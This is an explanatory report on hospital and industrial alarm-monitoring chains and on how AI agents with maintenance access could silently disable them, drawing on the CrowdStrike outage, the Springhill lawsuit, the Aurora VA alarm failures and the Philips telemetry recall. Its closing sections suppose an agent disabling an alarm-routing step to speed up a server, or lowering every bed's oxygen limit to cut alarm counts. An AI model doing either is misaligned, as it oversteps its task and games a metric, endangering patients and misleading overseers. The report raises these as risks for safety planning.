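# AI agents and life-critical monitoring in hospitals and infrastructure

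## How life-critical monitoring works, and where AI agents touch it

Life-critical monitoring is the continuous measurement of a patient or an industrial process by equipment that alerts a person when a reading becomes dangerous. Hospitals, power grids, pipelines and water works depend on it. A monitoring system is a chain made up of the sensor, the processing of its signal, the alarm, the delivery of the alarm, and the person who acts on it. Much of that chain consists of ordinary servers, network equipment and software, which technicians have to maintain and update.

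AI agents are beginning to get access to such computers. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan steps and carry them out with tools, for instance by running commands or changing settings. Agents have already deleted or altered live systems in other businesses. There appears to be no public case of an agent disabling a patient monitor or a control-room alarm, so the danger to monitoring is inferred from how the chain works and what agents can access.

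### From a chest electrode to a nurse's phone

Electrodes on the chest of an intensive-care patient pick up the heart's electrical activity, and a cable carries the signal to the bedside monitor. The monitor computes a heart rate and sounds an alarm when the rate falls outside limits that staff have set. Sowan, Reed and Staggers (2016), in *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors*, describe where the data go next at their hospital in San Antonio, Texas. A cable runs from each bedside monitor to a network switch, which passes the data to the central station (the screen and software that show many patients' monitors in one place). An interface then converts the data and sends them to the patient's electronic record. Alarms flash at the bedside and the central station at the same time. In some hospitals, additional software, usually called middleware, forwards selected alarms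 to the responsible nurse's phone.

A break in this chain rarely disables everything before it. When an electrode comes loose, the monitor can no longer measure the heart, but it can still report the failure. The Philips monitors in San Antonio raise physiological alarms about the patient and technical alarms when they can't measure. In a log extract from April 2014, a "leads off" alarm at one bed starts and clears within fifteen seconds.

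When the network fails, a bedside monitor keeps measuring and can still sound in the room. *Challenges With Continuous Pulse Oximetry Monitoring and Wireless Clinician Notification Systems* (Harsha, Paul and colleagues, 2019) reports such a failure from a trial in Hamilton, Canada. The trial assigned 1,030 surgical patients to finger-clip oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, with wireless alerts to nurses' pagers. At times the central station did not show data that the oximeters were recording, because a connection had failed somewhere between transmitter, access point, switch and station. The team at first suspected a recent upgrade of the hospital's wireless network and the new firmware that came with it. Monitors that dropped off the network also had to re-authenticate, which the firmware handled badly. Monitors that could not reach an access point beeped constantly, which alerted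 people in the room to a problem but led four patients to give up the monitoring.

The central station can fail to alarm while the rest of the chain works. In 2012 the German device regulator, BfArM, posted *Safety Notice for Intellivue Patient Monitors, Philips*, about a software version that might prevent alarms from showing or sounding at the central station. The primary alarm at the bedside was unaffected, so anyone within earshot of the room would still hear it.

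That protection is weaker for patients on telemetry, which continuously transmits heart rhythm and other signs to a screen at a central station away from the bed. These patients often wear a transmitter and have no bedside monitor. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (Shah and Senapati, 2026) identifies near-complete reliance on the central station as the main technical weakness of current telemetry. If the person watching the screen is absent or overloaded, nobody else learns of the alarm.

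AI agents could also affect monitoring through alarm-forwarding software. Shah and Senapati recommend middleware that sends only life-critical events to staff phones and passes them to someone else if nobody responds in time. *Remote Monitoring of Sustained Low-Efficiency Dialysis (SLED) Machines in Intensive Care Unit* describes a working system of this type, in use since 2015. Dialysis machines send text alerts to a server, which forwards them to phones. The recipient has to accept or reject each alert, and the system logs every step with a time stamp. If such a server stops, the equipment can still sound its own alarm, but staff who have come to rely on their phones may no longer be listening for it.

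The chain ends with a person, who may be busy with another patient or may have stopped reacting to alarms. Staff exposed to many false or unimportant alarms can respond more slowly or miss alarms, a problem called alarm fatigue. In Hamilton, 318 of the 1,030 patients had at least one false alarm, most often because the probe had moved, and nurses had to go back to the room to check. Shah and Senapati cite research in which only 10 to 20% of clinical alarms needed any intervention.

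### From a pressure sensor to an operator

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes. On a pipeline, a sensor turns pressure into an electrical signal, and a nearby controller reads it. The controller is a small, rugged computer that runs a fixed program, such as one that slows a pump when pressure rises. The controller also sends the reading to the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, the software operators use to monitor and control a plant, pipeline or grid. SCADA compares the reading with alarm limits and displays the reading in a control room that may be hundreds of kilometres away.

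If the operator's screen fails, the SCADA servers can keep collecting readings, and another screen may show them. If SCADA itself fails, the controller normally keeps regulating the pump, but the operator cannot see the line and has to send people to read gauges. If the controller fails, a hazardous plant may still have a safety instrumented system, a separate automatic system that brings the process to a safe state when a reading passes a limit. A failed sensor is harder to work around, since everything downstream depends on its reading unless a second sensor measures the same thing.

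In industry, a controller or a safety instrumented system can close a valve without waiting for anyone. A bedside monitor on a hospital ward does not treat the patient, and if its alarm reaches nobody, there is usually no automatic system to act instead.

Engineers commonly arrange industrial equipment by the Purdue model, which sorts devices and networks into levels from 0, the physical process, to 5, the company's business systems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists established and potential uses of AI at each level. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued this guidance jointly with agencies of six other countries.

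| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors, valves and motors | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1, local controllers | Programmable controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2, local supervision | SCADA, operator screens | Models that warn of early equipment faults |
| 3, site-wide supervision | Production management, databases of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
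| 4 and 5, business networks | Office and company-wide IT | Language models and agents for business processes, analysis of plant data |

According to CISA, predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3, while large language models, which most current agents use, typically run at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant. An agent working only on exported data cannot silence a control-room alarm. It could if it had a network path down to level 2 and an account that works there.

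### Evident and silent failure

An evident failure, such as a blank screen, is one staff notice at once. In a silent failure, the system looks normal but no longer warns them. Hospitals and control rooms have downtime procedures, which are rehearsed manual ways of working when computers are unavailable, but staff start them only when they know something has failed.

Damage to a monitoring system can take four forms, and the simplest is that the system stops working. Anyone sitting at a central station will usually notice if it goes dead, but a failure further along the chain can go unnoticed. If the server that forwards alarms to a nurse's phone is down, the phone stays silent, just as it does when there are no alarms.

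The system can also keep running but show stale or wrong data. If a pressure reading froze an hour ago at a normal value, the pipeline looks steady. The operator has no cue to doubt it unless the software flags outdated values.

A single setting can cause a third form of damage, in which the measurements stay intact but the alarms stop. In a 2016 recall, Philips warned customers that a configuration setting on a wearable monitor disabled the generation and delivery of heart-rhythm alarms to the central station. Hospitals had to keep the setting "Alarms On" at its factory default until they received new software. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, lists the recall under software design. A notice from Lægemiddelstyrelsen, the Danish medicines agency, describes a fault in the same product line. A pause in the alarms should have ended after one to three minutes, but in a non-standard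 configuration it lasted until somebody restarted the alarms by hand.

Finally, the system can lose its records. This may not endanger a patient at that moment, but staff need those records to find the other kinds of damage. The central station in San Antonio logs alarms and staff actions, including silencing an alarm, switching it off and changing its limit. Sowan and colleagues used that log to trace alarms they had thought were disabled to a monitor that a unit-wide settings change had missed. They also found a low-oxygen alarm set to sound only below 50%, which they call clearly unsafe. The central station starts to overwrite the log after 90 days, so if a bad setting goes unnoticed for longer, the log no longer shows who made it or when.

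### How an agent gets access

An AI agent works in a loop toward a goal set by a person or a schedule. The AI model writes an instruction for a tool, such as a command line, a web browser or a database connection. The surrounding program runs the instruction and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next step, continuing until it treats the goal as met. Most tools require a credential, meaning a password, key or token that belongs to an account. The computer that receives the command checks what the account is allowed to do but not whether the command is sensible, so an agent with an administrator's credential can generally do whatever the administrator could.

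The damage an agent can do therefore depends more on its access than on its assigned role. Clinical agents work mainly in the patient record and might summarise a chart, prepare an order or arrange follow-up care. IT maintenance agents restart services, install updates, free disk space and manage accounts. Coding agents edit programs and configuration files, and sometimes deploy the changes.

An agent that maintains IT systems can affect the monitoring that runs on them. In Hamilton the alerts crossed the hospital's wireless network, so a change to its channels or authentication could cut them off, whether a person or an agent made it. Central stations, which display patients' vital signs at places such as a nurse's workstation, are exposed in a similar way. FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in Certain GE Healthcare Clinical Information Central Stations* (2020) alerted hospitals to flaws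 in some of these machines. The American Hospital Association (2020) told its members that an attacker could take control of them remotely and silence alarms or generate false ones. Healthcare IT News' *FDA issues cybersecurity alert on GE Healthcare medical devices* quotes the agency's warning that an attack might happen "undetected and without user interaction". The FDA knew of no harm to patients at the time. The notice concerned intruders, not agents, but it shows that someone who controls the computer may also be able to control the alarms.

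Coding agents can affect monitoring less directly, by changing the software it runs on. The dialysis team wrote its own alert software, which runs partly on a Windows-based computer at each machine. If a hospital asked a coding agent to tidy up a similar program, the agent could mistakenly change the rule that selects which alerts go to phones. The mistake would take effect with the next update, even though the agent had never opened a patient's record. Whether it gets that far depends on change control, which requires people to review, test and approve changes to a live system and keep a way to reverse them.

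Public warnings about AI agents in hospitals mostly concern systems other than life-critical monitoring. In *Health care's emerging risk*, Bettelheim (2026) reports that giving agents broad access to health records, billing systems and communications platforms could lead to deleted information, changed passwords and altered doctors' orders. Imprivata warns in *Securing the Rise of Agentic AI in Healthcare* that runaway automation could disrupt scheduling, pharmacy and laboratory work and cause downtime without any cyberattack. Imprivata sells software that controls who can log in to hospital systems, so it benefits from such concern.

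### How many organisations use agents

The most quoted adoption figures come from a 2026 survey that Imprivata paid for. The research firm Vanson Bourne polled 250 US healthcare leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy. According to TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval*, 28% said their organisation had already deployed agents, and another 44% were running pilots or proof-of-concept projects. On provisioning, which means giving an agent its own identity and permissions, 37% described their approach as ad hoc or unapproved.

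The 72% figure in *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) refers to AI tools or agents that organisations deploy without formal IT approval "at least sometimes". A single unapproved transcription tool could meet that description. The figure suggests that IT departments do not have a full list of the AI in their buildings, which matters for any system that shares their network, but it does not measure how many agents can reach a monitor.

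*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) provides independent national figures for AI in general. One of the researchers works at the federal health-IT office and the other two at universities. They analysed 2,203 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2025 technology survey and found that 81% used some form of AI and 77% used generative AI, mainly to write up notes from recorded consultations. The survey had no question about agents, and none of the 16 uses it listed was IT maintenance or programming. The figures therefore leave out agents that do this work, which are the ones most likely to reach monitoring systems without having a clinical role.

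Other surveys give an idea of where agents work. TechTarget's *Health AI offers solid ROI, but threatens workforce cuts* covers a poll of 226 executives by the investor Bessemer Venture Partners and the consultancy Bain, both of which have business reasons to promote adoption. Of those polled, 67% reported semi- or fully autonomous agents in billing and payment, 49% in front-office work and only 4% in clinical work. Black Book Research's *Healthcare Leaders Identify Priorities for Agentic AI Adoption in 2027-2028* (2026) reports that 52.7% of 182 healthcare operators had at least one live agent workflow, but cautions that its hand-picked panel does not yield a national rate. If the 4% figure is roughly right, an agent that affects a monitor in the near future is more likely to be doing technical or administrative work in a hospital than clinical work.

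The evidence for industry is testimony, with no comparable count. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that early adopters are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some are exploring agents in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. Those uses would put agents well below the business levels where CISA found that language models typically operate. Lee heads Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, and he gives no numbers for agents. He adds that many operators already collect too little data from their plants to tell whether an attack, a malfunction or a mistake caused an incident.

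## An ordinary outage: the CrowdStrike update of July 2024 in hospitals

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world, including many in hospitals. People wrote the update, an automated check approved it, and hospitals switched to paper while technicians repaired the machines. AI agents were not involved. The outage gives a baseline for how well hospitals cope when a bad change reaches their computers and the failure is obvious.

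### How one file crashed the computers

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that organisations install on their computers to detect attacks. Part of Falcon runs as a kernel driver, inside the core of the operating system, where it can monitor which programs start and which files change. An error in a kernel driver can crash all of Windows, whereas an error in an ordinary program usually closes only that program.

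CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two routes by which Falcon receives updates. The first is for new versions of the program, which go through automated and manual testing. CrowdStrike then installs them on its own machines, passes them to early adopters and releases them to everyone. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second route is for small content files that define the suspicious behaviour Falcon looks for. CrowdStrike treats these files as configuration data, not code. In July 2024 it sent them out without a staged rollout, and the option to stay a version behind did not cover them.

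CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mistake made in February 2024, when a new version of Falcon gained the ability to inspect a Windows mechanism that programs use to exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 fields to compare, but the code supplied only 20 values. Testing did not reveal the mismatch because every test file had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never needed to look up the missing value. The feature passed a stress test on 5 March, and the first four sets of rules released for it caused no problems.

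At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more sets of rules, one of which required a specific match in the 21st field. The automated validator was also written to expect 21 values from Falcon, so it approved that set. On customers' machines, Falcon tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and instead read whatever came next in memory. It used that data as the address of some text, but the address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

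CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Computers that were off or offline during that time were unaffected, but the withdrawal came too late for many others. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops.

The repair needed people because of this loop. Falcon's driver loads early in start-up so that it can catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do. The faulty file was already on the disk, so an affected machine would typically crash again before it could download the corrected version. Someone usually had to start each machine in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that by 24 July the number of Windows machines online and running Falcon was more than 97% of its level before the update. The figure reached about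 99% on 29 July, and the remaining gap was within the normal weekly variation.

Falcon had also passed outside checks. Each new version of Falcon for Windows goes through Microsoft's certification programme, which includes tests with the latest content files at the time. A content file issued months later can change how the certified driver behaves, but nobody repeats the certification for it.

After the outage, CrowdStrike added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list. It also began to release content files in stages and gave customers more control over when and where to install them. A staged release could have exposed the original mistake on a small number of machines, though it would not have removed it.

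### How many hospitals the outage reached

On the day of the outage, the American Hospital Association told its members in *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) that some hospitals had noticed little or no effect. Others had disruptions to medical technology, communications and outside services, and some delayed or cancelled procedures or diverted patients. Local emergency call centres also went down, which affected hospitals whose own computers still worked.

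Tully and colleagues published the first large count a year later in JAMA Network Open. Without access to hospital networks, they regularly probed hospitals' internet-connected systems and recorded which ones stopped answering. They limited the study to hospitals that use patient-record software from Epic and have at least one public endpoint for exchanging records. Of 2,232 such hospitals, 759 (34.0%) had some systems stop responding on 19 July. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* breaks the total down by method: 460 hospitals showed up only in scans of network addresses, 206 only in checks of record-exchange endpoints, and 93 in both.

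The researchers then tried to identify what had failed. They found 1,098 disrupted services.

| Type of service | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-facing | 239 | Imaging platforms, staff portals for patient data, appointment portals, fetal monitoring |
| Hospital operations | 169 | Email, staff scheduling, security cameras, remote access |
| Research | 58 | Research systems |
| Irrelevant to ongoing services, or unidentified | 632 | Test systems, medical education websites |

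Many services came back within six hours, while 43 were out for more than 48.

These figures measure the reach of the outage better than its severity. About 57.5% of the failed services were unrelated to a hospital's current work or could not be identified, and a hospital counted as disrupted even if it lost only one service. The method also misses much of what matters for monitoring. A central station on a hospital's internal network does not normally answer probes from the internet, so it could have crashed without appearing in the data. When a fetal monitoring service stopped answering, the part that failed was probably the one that lets staff view tracings from elsewhere, and the bedside monitor may have kept running.

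CrowdStrike called the analysis "junk science" and objected that the researchers had not checked with the hospitals whether the systems ran Windows, whether they had CrowdStrike's software, or whether a failed response meant downtime. The researchers had acknowledged in their paper that an unresponsive address strongly suggests downtime but can have other explanations, and that their method is not definitive. They also noted that cloud-hosted systems and those behind firewalls are harder to measure, so hospitals with less sophisticated networks may be overrepresented.

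The objection is strongest against individual cases, because a scan cannot show why a particular server stopped responding. It applies less to the overall pattern. *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals*, in Becker's Hospital Review, explains that the team monitored the hospitals before, during and after the outage, which distinguishes a sudden loss from an address that never responded. The figure of 759 is best read as an estimate of how many hospitals had some disruption that day, most of it plausibly due to the update. The study did not measure harm to patients.

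### Working without computers

When computers fail, a hospital starts its downtime procedure, which typically sets out who declares the downtime, which paper forms replace which screens, how orders and test results travel between departments, and who enters the paper notes into the electronic record afterwards. Hospitals can practise this in planned drills. Healthcare Brew reports that clinicians at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, had to write patient information on paper during the CrowdStrike outage, and that the health system rushed to update its electronic records afterwards.

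A doctor named Kabir told Fortune (2024) that most clinicians had worked on paper at least once or twice. At the private hospital where he had worked a year earlier, a cyberattack forced staff to keep records by hand. Paper could replace the patient's chart, but cardiologists could not review electrocardiograms, the recordings of the heart's electrical activity.

Continuous monitoring is also difficult to do by hand. A nurse can write down a heart rate every fifteen minutes, but a dangerous rhythm may begin and end between two readings. To replace a central station, a hospital needs people close enough to see or hear the bedside monitors. Patients on telemetry who have no bedside monitor need a portable one, or someone to check on them repeatedly. This takes staff when everyone is already spending more of the day on paperwork.

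In May 2024, a cyberattack on the hospital owner Ascension took out electronic records and other systems. *Hospital Allegedly Skirting Ransomware Death Suit Settlement* (McGee, 2024) reports that the union for nurses and other staff at an Ascension hospital in Michigan petitioned for fewer patients per nurse during the recovery, because clinicians needed more time to obtain and document information by hand.

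The evidence on how well downtime procedures work is therefore mostly testimony. It shows that hospitals can keep treating patients for hours or weeks without their usual computers, but not how many errors occur in the meantime or whether practice reduces them. Executives describing what they have learned and a union seeking more staff also have reasons to emphasise different parts of the experience.

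### The Springhill case

A lawsuit over a birth in Alabama concerns the loss of monitoring itself. On 9 July 2019, Springhill Medical Center in Mobile suffered a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt an organisation's data and demand payment to release it. The hospital said publicly that it had shut down its network to contain the attack and that staff were still caring for patients safely. It was still restoring the network on 23 July.

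Teiranni Kidd arrived at the hospital on 16 July to have labour induced because she had high blood pressure. Her daughter, Nicko Silar, was born the next day with severe brain damage and the umbilical cord around her neck, and died nine months later. Kidd sued the hospital and the obstetrician, Katelyn Parnell.

A fetal monitor continuously traces the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions. Staff can normally read the tracing in the delivery room and on a screen at the nurses' station. Kidd's *First Amended Complaint* (2020) alleges that the attack cut off the view at the nurses' station, leaving only a paper tracing at the bedside. According to the complaint, this reduced the number of people watching the labour and removed usual layers of protection. The complaint also alleges that staff had to use paper forms with outdated terminology, some of which had not been in use for years.

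The complaint gives a timeline of the morning:

- The tracing was normal at about 9:00, after some 22 hours of normal tracings.
- At about 9:30 the baby's heart rate began to drop repeatedly.
- At 10:10 staff stopped the drug that was strengthening the contractions.
- At 10:29 the heart rate was too fast and varied very little.
- From 10:31 the tracing had significant gaps. A nurse noted at 10:34 that the monitor straps had come off and that she had adjusted the monitor.
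- At 10:50 a nurse called Parnell to report that Kidd was ready to push.
- Kidd gave birth at 11:23 or 11:25, without a caesarean section.

If this account is accurate, monitoring failed in two ways. Because of the network failure, staff outside the room could not see the readings at any point in the labour, and loose straps interrupted the measurement in the last hour. A working screen at the nurses' station would have shown the same gaps. But the heart rate had been changing for an hour before the gaps began, and with a working screen more people might have seen the changes and called the obstetrician.

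Parnell's messages support part of that argument. Schneier's *A Death Due to Ransomware* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of her texts to the nurse manager. She wrote that she would have delivered the baby by caesarean section if she had seen the monitor readout, and asked why nobody had notified her. The messages suggest that information in the room did not reach the person who could order the operation. It is unclear from them whether the attack was the reason, since a nurse at the bedside could also have telephoned her.

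According to the Associated Press' *Suit blames baby’s death on cyberattack at Alabama hospital*, the hospital argued that any blame lay with its co-defendant, Parnell, who knew about the cyberattack, while Parnell denied doing anything that hurt the baby.

These claims never went to trial. McGee reports that Kidd and the hospital settled on 15 April 2024, two weeks before the trial was due to begin. On 16 May Kidd's lawyers asked the court to enforce the settlement, alleging that the hospital had refused to pay and was demanding new terms. The amount is concealed in the court documents. The settlement did not establish that the attack caused the death, so news reports that call this the first death from ransomware claim more than the legal outcome supports.

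### Measuring harm to patients

Individual deaths are hard to attribute to an outage even when investigators look closely. In September 2020, early reports blamed a ransomware attack on University Hospital Düsseldorf for the death of a woman the hospital could not admit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infant Fatality Could Be First Recorded Ransomware Death* notes the later conclusion that she was so ill she would probably have died even if the hospital had admitted her.

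McGee summarises research in the Journal of the American Medical Association on disruptive ransomware attacks against California hospitals between 2014 and 2020. The research compares many hospitals, so it does not depend on a single disputed case. Emergency visits and admissions fell temporarily at the attacked hospitals, while emergency visits rose at nearby hospitals that were not attacked. The attacks thus changed where patients received care and increased demand on hospitals whose own computers worked normally.

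This study measured hospital use, which is only an indirect guide to patients' health. A person who reaches a neighbouring hospital slightly later may do just as well, or may be harmed by the delay, as can happen with a stroke. Visit counts cannot distinguish these outcomes, and they don't show how the outage affected patients already in hospital, who depend most on monitoring.

The California pattern also depends on a working hospital nearby. Ransomware generally hits one hospital or one owner at a time. The CrowdStrike update reached customers everywhere within the same 78 minutes, so a hospital trying to divert patients could find that its neighbour had the same problem. Any automatically updated software that many hospitals share creates this risk, and a downtime procedure that relies on diversion would not cover it.

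### Staff knew that systems were down

In July 2024, computers stuck on an error screen clearly needed repair. Hospitals could start their downtime procedures and send technicians to the machines, and clinicians had reason to check patients in person. The failure at Springhill was also evident, because the hospital itself had shut down the network. Staff there also had a chance to compensate, and the hospital mentioned them "utilizing downtime procedures" in its statements.

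During an outage, it is more useful for staff to know which protections have stopped working than to know only that the network is down. Parnell asked why nobody had notified her, which suggests that she expected a colleague to be watching the tracing, even though the hospital says she knew about the attack. In that situation, a hospital can tell each doctor which screens are out and assign someone to stay with the patient. Kidd says nobody told her about the attack, so she could not choose to give birth elsewhere. A better downtime procedure can address these failures of communication during a known outage, but it doesn't help when a telemetry screen looks normal after its alarms have stopped.

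## Heart monitoring that failed without anyone noticing

In spring 2023, a monitoring system at a veterans' hospital in Aurora, Colorado, raised four red alarms about a patient's oxygen. The technician watching the screens didn't call anyone until about 19 minutes after the fourth alarm. From July 2022 to July 2024, a Philips service for heart patients living at home failed to pass some abnormal rhythms to the technicians who should have reviewed them. The sensors and screens kept working in both cases, so staff had no reason to start a downtime procedure.

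### Missed oxygen alarms in Aurora

The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) investigated the telemetry unit at the department's Rocky Mountain Regional VA Medical Center. According to its report, *Failures by Telemetry Medical Instrument Technicians and Leaders’ Response* (2024), nine technicians watched at least 86 beds in several parts of the hospital. They had to tell the responsible nurse immediately about any significant change, and they had Vocera devices, which hospital staff use to call one another.

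The patient was in their late sixties and had lung cancer and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A doctor had ordered continuous oxygen monitoring and wanted a call if the level fell below 88%. Two days after admission, the system logged four red alarms for low oxygen within six minutes. The technician's call log shows no outgoing call until about 19 minutes after the last alarm. A minute after that call, staff found the patient unresponsive and without a pulse. They tried assisted breathing but did not try to restart the heart, because the patient had a do-not-resuscitate order. A doctor declared the patient dead several minutes later.

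The technician told the inspectors that they had alerted a nursing assistant, but neither the assistant nor the nurse could remember the patient. The technician had not filled in the log of calls to nurses, and the nurse had not recorded the emergency in the patient's chart, so the inspectors could not determine when the nurse learned that the patient's oxygen was falling.

It is also unclear which setting was wrong. Twelve days after the death, another technician told the unit's manager that this colleague habitually disabled oxygen alarms, changed alarm limits and put the Vocera device on "do not disturb". An internal review concluded that the technician "had the alarms off", and a briefing for VA leaders stated that changed oxygen limits had kept the alarms from alerting nurses. Yet the system had logged four red alarms, and the technician acknowledged them to the inspectors. Both accounts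 could be true if only the sound was off, but the inspectors did not determine whether it was. The do-not-disturb setting explains less, because it would mainly block calls to the technician, and the missing call that afternoon was from the technician to a nurse.

The inspectors wrote that they were unable to determine whether the late response caused or contributed to the patient's death, though elsewhere they wrote that the delay could have seriously injured the patient and "possibly contributed to the patient's death". The patient was gravely ill, and a VA risk manager for the region thought that a faster response might not have changed the outcome. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient dies after employee missed clinical alarms, probe finds* opens by saying the patient died "after a hospital technician turned off their notification device", which suggests a cause that the inspectors did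 not establish.

A second case at the hospital, in late summer 2023, involved a patient with an implanted defibrillator, a device that shocks the heart out of dangerous rhythms. Early one morning the patient described symptoms that can precede a shock. Several hours later, a technician gave the nurse a printout showing that the patient's heart had gone into ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, at the time of the symptoms. The nurse noted that the warning came late because the alarms had been off earlier in the shift. According to the VA Office of Inspector General, staff reported that a different technician had turned off the sound. The patient went home two days later on a higher dose of heart medication.

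In the second case the failure lasted hours, and the patient's symptoms gave staff an independent sign of trouble. The first technician's habits continued for an unknown period before a colleague reported them. Managers had known since September 2022 that some technicians were not following the alarm rules. In November 2022 they sent all technicians a letter telling them not to turn off alarms or alarm sounds, and not to change limits unless a nurse or doctor asked. The managers told the inspectors they had checked compliance but could not produce any results.

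Nobody filed a patient-safety report about the death. The colleague who raised the concern expected the supervisors to file one, while the manager thought the witness should. The hospital's risk manager said staff would have rejected the report anyway, because they treated the matter as one person's misconduct. They had rejected the report on the second patient after managers opened a separate inquiry. The hospital could deal with the employee, but it had no working process for finding out why a technician could silence a patient's alarm without anyone else seeing it.

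The hospital system had faced similar criticism after an earlier patient's death. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Telemetry Monitoring Issues, VA Eastern Colorado Health Care System* (2010) recommended an evaluation of the whole telemetry programme, and the 2024 inspectors again recommended a comprehensive review.

### A disabled step in Philips' home-monitoring service

Mobile cardiac telemetry lets a doctor monitor a patient's heart while the patient lives at home. A wearable device records the heart's electrical activity, and an algorithm flags possible rhythm problems. The recordings go to Philips' Monitoring Service Application, where a cardiology technician reviews them and decides which to report to the doctor. The service is not meant for patients who need hospital monitoring for life-threatening rhythms, but some of the events it handles still need prompt attention.

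FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* describes a failure in the routing between the recording and the technician. Some events that arrived from July 2022 to July 2024 did not reach a technician, and some of those met the criteria for notifying the doctor. They included:

- atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke
- pauses in the heartbeat
- abnormally fast rhythms that start in the upper or lower chambers
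- second- or third-degree block, in which some or all of the signals from the upper chambers fail to reach the lower ones.

FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) attributes the failure to a disabled step called "Secondary Analysis". The agency classed the cause as "Use error". Philips (2025) called it a "software configuration issue" and said the recall did not involve updating the device's software. The recall covers versions 6.5 to 7.4 of the application, so the step apparently stayed disabled through several updates.

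A single copy of the software served 41,282 customers. In Aurora, a technician's change could affect the patients on that technician's screens, whereas this setting affected medical practices across the United States. The fault was also hard to detect from any one practice, because a doctor whose patient had five recorded episodes might receive a report showing three, which would look the same as a report for a patient who had only three. The technicians still had recordings to review, because the fault affected only some events.

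Philips says it found the problem by acting on "post market surveillance signals", meaning information it collects about products already in use, but it doesn't describe the signals. It wrote to customers on 18 December 2024, about five months after the affected period ended. Doctors could then ask Philips to reprocess the data for all, some or none of their patients. According to the FDA notice, any urgent event found this way would appear in a summary report without triggering the usual urgent notification. Philips left it to doctors to inform patients.

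The FDA knows of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the fault. These reports do not prove that a timely warning would have prevented each injury. The true number could also be higher, because a doctor who never received a recording of atrial fibrillation would have little reason to connect a patient's later stroke with the monitoring service.

### Why an agent could make the same mistake

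Nothing in either investigation suggests that an AI agent was involved. The cases are relevant because the settings involved are ordinary configuration that technicians routinely change, and an agent with the right account can change them too.

When someone changes a setting, software usually checks only that the new value is permitted. "Off" is permitted for many alarms because staff sometimes need to silence one, for example while replacing a sensor. An oxygen limit of 50%, like the one Sowan and colleagues found in San Antonio, is also valid, so the software saves it and confirms the change. It does not check whether the limit is safe for the particular patient.

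An agent would receive the same confirmation and could reasonably treat the task as finished. Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce the load on a server that processes heart recordings. The agent finds a step named "Secondary Analysis" that uses a lot of computing time. It mistakes the step for a repeat of the first analysis, as a human engineer could, and disables it. The server runs faster and the error log stays empty.

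The usual checks after maintenance would miss a silenced alarm, because they test whether a service is running, how quickly it responds and whether it has logged errors. One way to find the fault is to test the whole chain, for instance by sending a simulated dangerous rhythm from the sensor end and confirming that the right person receives a warning. Another is to compare the number of events that arrive with the number that technicians review. In Philips' case, regular comparisons would probably have exposed the gap long before two years had passed, provided they counted events before the disabled step.

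The Aurora case also shows the weakness of relying on instructions. The hospital's letter prohibited technicians from turning off alarms, but the system evidently still let them do it. An instruction to an AI agent has the same weakness if the agent's account can change alarm settings. Removing that permission is more reliable, though a person then has to make every legitimate change.

### Alarm fatigue, and how a good task can go too far

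Some alarm changes are legitimate because they reduce false alarms, which contribute to alarm fatigue. The VA inspectors cite a 2013 warning from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, that alarm fatigue can lead clinicians to ignore alarms or turn them off. The inspectors did not establish whether alarm fatigue explained the technicians' behaviour in Aurora.

Catholic Health World quotes a Joint Commission estimate that up to 99% of alarms do not indicate an emergency. That figure is an upper limit, so it is a poor guide to a typical ward. In the Hamilton oximeter trial, which counted false alarms directly on a smaller scale, 31% of patients had at least one.

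Hospitals have tried to reduce false alarms. Leaders of such projects at several Catholic hospitals told Catholic Health World they were certain of their results. The magazine also cites a Kaiser Health News report that no national data exist on whether false and unnecessary alarms have become less common.

A hospital might ask an agent to reduce false oxygen alarms on a ward. The agent could search the alarm log for beds where a loose probe causes most of the false alarms, and nurses could then replace or reposition those probes. The agent could also lower the alarm limit from 88% to 80% for every bed. A doctor may have decided that a lower limit is appropriate for a patient with chronic lung disease, but the same change could remove an early warning for the patient in the next bed.

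Both approaches reduce the number of alarms, so a hospital cannot tell from the number alone which one the agent took. The dangerous change may well produce the larger reduction, and turning off every alarm would produce the largest. To know whether the work succeeded, the hospital also has to check whether staff still learn of real emergencies, and how quickly. Such emergencies are rare on any one ward, so a limit that is too low could remain in place for weeks before a patient needed the missing alarm.

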